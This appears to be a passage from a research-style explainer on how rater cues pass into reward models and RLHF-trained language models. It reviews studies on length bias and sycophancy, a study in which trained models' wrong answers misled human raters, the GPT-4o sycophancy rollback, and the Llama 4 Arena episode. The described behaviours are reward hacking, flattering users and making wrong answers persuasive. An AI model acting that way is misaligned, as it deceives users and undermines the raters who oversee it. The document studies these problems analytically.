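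Experts and ordinary raters can also disagree. In DICES, an in-house safety expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert alone judged 30% unsafe, and the crowd alone judged 4% unsafe. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know, or noticed harms that it missed. The crowd was probably wrong if the criterion is company policy, but the experts may have been too strict if it is what the public considers unsafe. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so disagreement may be less common in ordinary ones.

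One group of raters may give lower scores than another throughout but distinguish mild cases from severe ones just as well, so a difference in average ratings doesn't show which group judges better. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how strongly each group's scores respond to severity. It tests the method on AI-generated images that crowd raters had scored from 0 to 4 and trained raters had labelled safe or unsafe under set guidelines.

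### Measuring both sides of the lens

No study appears to have used the same answers and an independent measure of harm to estimate both how well these safety cues predict harm and how much raters rely on them. DICES comes close because it has many raters and separate expert labels, but the experts read the same wording as the crowd, so the same cues could have influenced them. A study that avoided this problem would need four steps.

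1. Collect ordinary requests and answers from current models, including refusals, partial answers and full ones.
2. Have specialists judge what could happen if someone acted on each answer. They would work from a plain list of the information in it, without apologies, standard disclaimers or tone, but with any specific warnings that might prevent harm. They would check doses against guidelines and test code where this is safe. They would also have to agree on who is likely to be asking, for instance how many in a thousand people who send a given request mean harm.
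3. Have other people rate the original answers for safety. Each answer would need many raters from different backgrounds, and each rater would see some answers twice.
4. Measure the cues and run two regressions, one on the specialists' judgments and one on the ratings.

An experiment could then test whether an apology causes raters to judge an answer as safer. Researchers could use Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's method with people, adding an apology to some harmful answers and some harmless ones and showing each version to a different group. If the apology made harmful answers seem safer, it would be influencing raters even though the answers were just as harmful.

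Even so, apologies may well be a valid sign of safety in ordinary use. The regressions would show whether raters give them more weight than their validity justifies.

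## How does a reward model learn the raters' cues?

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could rate, so developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. The model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It learns which properties of an answer matter by training on pairs in which raters preferred one answer to the other. Developers don't specify these properties.

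### Learning from wins and losses

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, with a score for each answer instead of each chatbot. If *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that A wins is:

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ʙ − *r*ᴀ))

The loss for a training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

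loss = −log *P*(chosen answer wins)

If both answers have the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over a plain one 65.5% of the time, and the reward model can't detect anything else about the answers. The average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability is also 65.5%, so bulleted answers score log(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points higher. Because the loss depends only on which answer won, this gap is the same whether people like bullets, the bulleted answers are more accurate, or they come from a chatbot that people like for other reasons.

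A reward model can measure length or bullets almost without error, but accuracy is hard to judge from the text. The model may therefore attribute to length or bullets some of the effect on ratings that it would attribute to accuracy if it could detect accuracy perfectly. Take the earlier rater who gave evidence a weight of 0.6 and ignored length, where the two cues had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the model's estimate of evidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the real amount, and its errors are unrelated to length. A regression will then give the estimate a weight of 0.36 and length a weight of 0.17, so the model will use length even though the rater didn't.

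### A model of the judge

A reward model resembles a bootstrapping formula, which applies a judge's own weights with perfect consistency. Kaufmann and Wittmann compared such formulas with judges on 52 tasks from 35 studies. The formulas were more accurate on 42, and the average gain in achievement was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that expertise made the difference. A reward model may also be more accurate than many of the people it learned from.

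A reward model may also follow raters' misleading cues more strictly than the raters do. In the earlier two-cue example, the ratings correlated 0.6 with length and 0.3 with evidence, and consistency was 0.67. If the inconsistency is random, a formula with the same weights correlates 0.6 / 0.67 = 0.89 with length and 0.3 / 0.67 = 0.45 with evidence. The formula is more accurate than the rater, but it also depends more on length.

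The formula also makes a different kind of error from the rater. The rater sometimes overrates a short answer by accident, and such accidents cancel out over many ratings. The formula's errors consistently favour long answers. A language model trained on its scores can exploit these errors, unlike random ones, by writing more.

Comparisons between people and reward models can make the model look more biased than the people whose choices it learned from. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, a reward model that has learned this perfectly will give the longer one a slightly higher score every time. Its predicted probability is correct, but a researcher who only checks which score is higher will find that the model scores the longer answer higher in 100% of pairs.

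A real reward model can do more than add up two cues. It processes the whole text, so it may learn some of what *C* stands for in the equation, such as whether a claim is plausible. It also learns from many people's judgments, so it mostly learns the preferences they share.

### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that when labels slightly favour longer answers, a reward model's scores can depend heavily on length. They trained reward models on three datasets, using a now long-obsolete 7-billion-parameter language model. Paid annotators had labelled only one of these datasets, WebGPT. The labels in Stack came from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and those in RLCD came from the instructions a language model had been given for writing each answer, such as to be unhelpful.

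The correlations in the table are between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt. "Balanced" means the researchers removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
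| Accuracy, balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The WebGPT reward model depended on length the most, even though its annotators favoured longer answers the least. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the annotators' preferences 55.7% of the time, and the model matched them only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little besides length. After the data was balanced for length, its accuracy was barely above chance. The Stack model kept more of its accuracy, so it had learned other useful features.

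Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often hardly changed the RLCD model's correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues think a minority of easy examples may explain this. During training, the models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. They became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. A model therefore may not learn equally from long and short winners, even when the data contains equal numbers of both.

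The researchers also trained language models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. The results on the other two datasets were equally close. The judges were language models standing in for people, and may have preferred longer answers themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight drafts gave even longer answers on WebGPT but won only 48% of the time.

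### Rewritten answers with five cues

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) is the most direct comparison of people and reward models. It covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority verdict was used. Four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters then scored the same pairs.

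The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They also preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, but favoured sycophancy slightly less. Across all five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, which the paper calls the miscalibration rate.

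The researchers also correlated each cue with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People as a group preferred the shorter version, while the reward models preferred the longer one. Greater consistency can strengthen a correlation but not reverse a preference, so these models did more than apply those people's weights consistently.

### Did human ratings cause the excess?

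Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 answer pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They attribute these choices to human annotators and suggest that the reward models amplified the preferences they learned from people.

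But people made few of the choices in the training data, which came from a collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The reward models used the collection's second version, which may differ slightly from the breakdown below.

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 (73%) | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 (10%) | GPT-4 |
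| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 (9%) | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 (8%) | Listed as people |

Even the last row is doubtful. Liu and colleagues built those pairs with a rule that prefers refusal if the request is harmful and compliance if it is harmless, so nobody had to compare the two answers. *WildGuard* (2024), the source of this data, describes human annotation of its test set, but Liu and colleagues used the training set. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, 9% of the total, clearly reflect people's ratings of the answers.

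The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. The figure may not indicate a bias, since 64% of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics or coding, where numbered steps can make an answer better. ArmoRM may have inherited some of its preferences from people, but this study can't show that.

The labels also don't explain the models' preference for length and vagueness very well. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that these cues had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new raters' choices. If the models had simply copied an imbalance in the labels, the labels should have favoured long and vague answers more than the raters did. One possible explanation is that longer answers in the training data usually contained more information, and few were merely padded. The models may also have had some of these preferences before they were trained on ratings, because a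 reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) supports that last possibility, though it studied language models answering multiple-choice questions, not reward models. The parts of the network that made the models follow cues, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, already existed after pretraining, before the models had learned to act as assistants. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the cues' effect.

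Human ratings can also teach a reward model the wrong cues. People supplied the WebGPT labels, yet the resulting reward model mostly measured length. In another case, reversing 1,000 Arena votes made a reward model much less likely to favour unsafe answers.

### What the human sample can support

For four of the cues, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. For vagueness, three of the researchers rated the answers themselves, because the questions were about research on language processing. They knew what the study was testing, which may have made them harder on vague answers than other experts would be.

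The sample is large enough to show what people preferred on average. The 33.7% for length corresponds to 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, with a margin of error of about ten points. The sample is much less informative about individual pairs. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, or slightly less if they could also call a tie, as these raters could. Unanimity was higher for jargon (32%), structure (42%) and vagueness (57%).

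If the majority verdict on a pair is close to random, any reward model will disagree with it about half the time. Some of the 39.4% disagreement was therefore unavoidable. The sycophancy pairs also share a weakness with Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, because the raters were judging replies to someone else's opinions, which in this case a language model had made up.

### Repair with counterexamples

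To reduce the reward models' reliance on the cues, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on new pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The original winner was still labeled as the better answer in the new pair. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue, and for structure and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples from Arena.

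Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and reward models preferred the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the changes for each cue in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cue | Preference for the cue | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
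| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Miscalibration clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It got worse for structure and sycophancy, though those changes may be due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect, because the answer with the added cue loses in every rewritten pair. The model learns to penalise the cue whether or not people like it, and people liked structure about as much as the models already did. To teach a model to ignore a cue, a developer could add it to winning answers as often as to losing ones.

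### Language models as judges

Developers can also skip the reward model and ask a general language model which of two answers is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs of answers to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split. Replacing people with an AI judge can therefore increase reliance on a cue, as it did for length in AlpacaEval.

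When an AI judge ignores a valid cue, it may have missed the cue or detected it without using it. Researchers can only infer which of these happened from a person's judgments, but they can inspect a language model's internal activations. *Represented but misread*, the November 2026 study that applied the lens model to hotel reviews, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on those activations. Given one truthful and one deceptive review, the probes ranked them correctly about 96% to 98% of the time, compared with only 50% to 73% for the models' own answers.

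The models contained the information but made little use of it in their answers. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they learned from correctly labelled reviews, which the models didn't have. A probe also can't show that the model itself could have used the information.

On another task, several post-trained models read cues backwards. When asked whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, they had matching scores (*G*) between −0.49 and −0.61. They took long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages in this set contained more of both. Where developers had published intermediate versions of a model, most of the wider decline in such judgments appeared while the model was learning to imitate example conversations, before any training on preferences, so ratings weren't the main cause. The same kind of training doesn't always make judgments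 worse, since it greatly improved some models' judgments of whether negated statements were true.

An experiment in the same study shows how labels can teach a judge cues that work in one setting and fail in another. The researcher trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies also received about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI, either correctly or at random. The table gives the approximate chance that a copy rated a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. Guessing would give 50%.

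| Texts judged | No labelled texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 42% | 54% | over 99% |
| Local newspaper articles | 48% | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 51% | 84% |
| Chat messages | 51% | 44% | 34% |

Training on correct labels made the model excellent at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a news article, but worse than chance at judging chat messages. The differences between human and AI news partly reverse in chat messages. A probe could still tell human from AI chat messages, so the training had mainly changed how the model used its information. A reward model could fail in the same way if it learned from accurate ratings of one kind of answer and a developer then used it to score another kind.

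Asking an AI judge about a cue doesn't reveal how much weight it gives that cue. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had a better track record. In separate requests, they asked which source was more reliable and which report the model accepted. They then swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choice of report changed.

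| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All of these models could identify which source had the better record, but some hardly used that information. That may be reasonable, because the scenarios had no single right answer and other evidence also mattered. GPT-5.4, for example, responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations. The order of the text, a less defensible influence, shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

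The weights were also easy to change. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing evidence to the prompt, the effect of the track records grew by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. In a 9-billion-parameter model given the same principle, sensitivity to the source of the evidence changed, but the use of track records did not change comparably.

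## How does training on ratings change a model's answers?

A reward model only scores answers, so developers use its scores to adjust the language model that writes them. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that the effect is easiest to see in style. Before this training, Llama 3.1 405B completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then rambled on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model trained on ratings answered in one short sentence.

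Training on ratings can improve a model's answers, but it can also make them longer or more flattering, depending on which answers get high rewards.

### Making high-reward answers more likely

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training changes the frequency of a behaviour. They treat a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The model before training is the base policy. Training looks for a policy that maximises average reward minus a penalty for differing from the base policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, divided by a number *β*. A larger *β* weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly for reward.

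The policy that does best under this rule has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(*βr*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *Z* is the average of exp(*βr*) over the base policy's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If *β* is 1 and one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7.

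The change in any behaviour follows from this. Let *g* be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*

The covariance is over the base policy's answers. It is positive, and the behaviour becomes more common, exactly when answers with the behaviour have a higher average exp(*βr*) than answers without it. The reason for the high reward makes no difference, so a behaviour can spread because raters like it or because it tends to occur together with something they like.

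Suppose a base policy agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 points higher than every other answer. With *β* = 1, agreement rises to 29%, and with *β* = 4 it rises to 65%. If the base policy agreed in only 1% of answers, the same reward gap would raise agreement to 1.6% with *β* = 1 and 7% with *β* = 4. A behaviour that the base policy almost never shows will therefore stay rare after training, unless the optimisation is strong or the reward gap is large.

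For small *β*, the formula becomes simpler:

change ≈ *β* × Cov(*g*, *r*) = *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

The share of base answers with the behaviour is *p*. In the example, this gives an increase of 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, which raises agreement from 20% to 28%, close to the exact 29%.

Under strong optimisation, the average reward can be a poor guide to how answers will change, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the change reverses. For example, suppose half of the answers agree with the user and have a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, nine in ten have a reward of 0 and one in ten has a reward of 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and at *β* = 0.2 agreement rises slightly, from 50% to 51%. At *β*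 = 1 it falls to 15%, because the few corrections with a reward of 5 now get most of the weight.

Real training only approximates this formula. The algorithms have limited computing time, and the network may not be able to represent the ideal policy.

### Keeping the best of 16 answers

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-*N* sampling, the language model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the result is similar:

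change in the behaviour's frequency = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N* − 1))

For each answer, *U* is the share of the base policy's answers that have the same or a lower reward. With *N* = 16, an answer with *U* = 0.95 becomes 7.4 times as likely as it was under the base policy, while an answer with *U* = 0.5 is almost never selected.

Best-of-16 shows what happens to the rater in the earlier two-cue example, who relied mostly on length although evidence was the better sign of correctness. Assume that length, evidence and correctness all follow normal distributions, and that the reward model has learned the rater's weights exactly and applies them without noise. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The reward correlates 0.894 with length and 0.447 with evidence, so the chosen answers rise by:

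length: 1.766 × 0.894 = 1.58 standard deviations

evidence: 1.766 × 0.447 = 0.79

correctness: 0.1 × 1.58 + 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.63

The table compares this with a reward model that weights the cues correctly.

| Average rise, in standard deviations | Rater's weights | Correct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| Evidence | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 1.07 |

If the drafts average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the answers are about 458 words long under the rater's weights and about 329 under the correct weights.

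Training still makes the answers more correct, but the rater's habits limit the gain to 0.63, or 59% of the possible 1.07. This fraction equals the rater's matching score (*G* = 0.59) because, under these assumptions, the gain in correctness is always 1.766 × *G* × *R*ₑ. A developer could conclude that the training had worked or that the model had learned to pad, depending on whether they looked only at correctness or only at length.

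If the less consistent rater picked the best of the 16 answers in person, correctness would rise by only 0.42 and length by 1.06.

### Why a cue can lose its validity

In the example, correctness keeps rising with more drafts. With 100 drafts instead of 16, correctness would rise by 0.90 and length by 2.24. But the cues don't work equally well on the resulting answers.

In a best-of-16 selection, a long answer can win on length but a short one needs unusually good evidence, so the short winners tend to have more evidence. Among the winners, the correlation between length and correctness falls from 0.1 to about −0.2, even though selection doesn't change the answers themselves. The rater's achievement on these answers falls from 0.24 to about 0.09, partly because they all score highly on the mixture of cues that the rater uses. Ratings can therefore become less accurate after optimisation even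 if the rater is as careful as before and the model has learned no tricks.

Further training can do more damage, because the language model can learn to produce the cue without the quality that used to come with it. In the earlier variant of the example, length and evidence had a correlation of 0.8, so length would have a validity of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, of which 0.48 comes from its correlation with evidence. If the model then learned to write long answers whether or not it had evidence, that correlation would disappear and length's validity would fall to about 0.1.

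This would fit Kapur and colleagues' finding that longer descriptions tended to be more detailed when people wrote them, but not when GPT-4o-mini did. Their experiment can't show that training on ratings caused this difference.

Gao and colleagues found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can lower true performance (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). In the two-cue example, this could happen if the model padded its answers so much that it left out evidence or added mistakes.

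### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

In the best-known experiment on this with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judged whether the models' answers from before and after the training were correct. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

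One task was reading comprehension. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Three to five people without time limits had already determined the correct answer. The other task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

The researchers used three rewards:

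- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments.
- In a separate run on the same reading task, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this was meant to imitate them. It correlated 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

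The raters were 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with experience in Python. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

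| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved an answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed, but people approved more of their answers. With the task-specific reward, people judged answers less accurately than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

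Wen and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result didn't come from a few gullible raters. Raters also worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task, and they spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the original model's. When the researchers instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

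Raters' comments suggest which cues stopped working. Before training, raters could often spot the reading model's wrong answers because it defended one answer and then chose the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more persuasive. A coherent argument with quotations is normally a reasonable sign that someone has read the passage.

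On the programming task, raters looked for familiar mistakes and ran a few simple tests. The trained model made fewer of those mistakes, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which made raters more likely to rely on tests.

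### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut passages off after 482 tokens, so the reading model hadn't received most of each passage. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without the passage.

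A model in this position can learn to sound right, but it can't learn to be right, because it doesn't have the answer in most cases and the reward can't depend on whether an argument matches the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose either "A" or "B" about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so the passages explain most of the gain. But even without the passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something else about the old setup.

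According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. This defense has some merit, but Wen and colleagues' raters did have the passage, though little time to read it, while their reward models had nothing to check an argument against. Withholding the passage from the model that has to answer also doesn't imitate any limitation of the raters. Wen and colleagues' paper presented the training as ordinary practice and didn't mention either restriction.

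The challenge is also limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors more convincing. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

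The original experiment is still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained on a reward based on superficial cues, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

### When do raters' preferences increase agreement?

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues also derived what raters have to prefer for the problem to get worse. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong. Pair each answer that agrees with the user with each answer that corrects the mistake, and let *P* be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. Their bias is:

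*B* = average of log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over all such pairs

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, *B* equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Weak optimisation then increases agreement whenever *B* is positive. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model only roughly, *B* has to be large enough to outweigh the error for this result to hold.

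Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 95% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of the comparisons overall, but weak optimisation would still reduce it because *B* is slightly negative (−0.08).

The condition also concerns only prompts in which the user is wrong, so the preference Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeing with users who are right doesn't make *B* positive. That preference could still cause sycophancy in practice, because a reward model that can't detect whether a user is right may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that the reward model learns the correct preferences for each prompt separately.

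Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. The Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed are consistent with this but can't confirm it.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement over accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user either adds a mistaken guess or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human preferences, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward.

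The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the exceptions may have little to do with agreement. The instructions to be supportive probably changed the tone and length of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to style. Some prompts also contained no clear mistake. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

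The researchers then tested whether these reward gaps predict the effect of optimisation. For each prompt, they drew *N* answers from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, larger values of *N* made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. This is a useful check because the model that wrote these answers hadn't produced the original reward gaps. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

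### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is:

*λ* = (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average over its other answers. In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer had a reward 0.5 points higher, *λ* is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with the penalty is closest to the one training would have produced without it. The penalty should therefore change the rest of what the model learns from ratings as little as possible.

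The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the base policy already had. Calculating it for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also suggests a single penalty for all false claims, which would prevent sycophancy from increasing only on average. The researchers didn't test either version, though they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* sampling.

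Penalising a model for agreeing with users who are wrong requires a program that recognises agreement, including implied agreement. Training may produce answers that please the user without triggering the program. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true statements. This is easy for questions with known answers, but for those the developer could also reward correctness directly. For advice about a quarrel or a business plan, deciding whether the user is wrong may be as hard as rating the answer.

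### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, as well as ones that confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

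The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

This fits the mechanism well. People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. Adding a reward that favours agreement, or giving less weight to one that opposes it, makes the model more likely to agree with users.

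The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from removing one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

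OpenAI's testing also depended on what users liked. In a trial before the release, a small number of users got the new model and seemed to prefer it. This was weak evidence that the model was better, because a model trained on users' approval should do well in a test of that approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

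### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Earlier the same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the version Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and changed its rules.

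The news site The Decoder reported that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoji. That version ranked second on Arena, or fifth after style control. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

The gap between second and 32nd place suggests that a developer can gain many votes by tuning a model for conversation. The gap doesn't show that length and emoji won those votes, because the two versions may have differed in many other ways. Adjusting for measured style lowered the experimental version by only three places. The rest of its advantage could have come from an engaging manner, which the adjustment doesn't account for, or from better answers to the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

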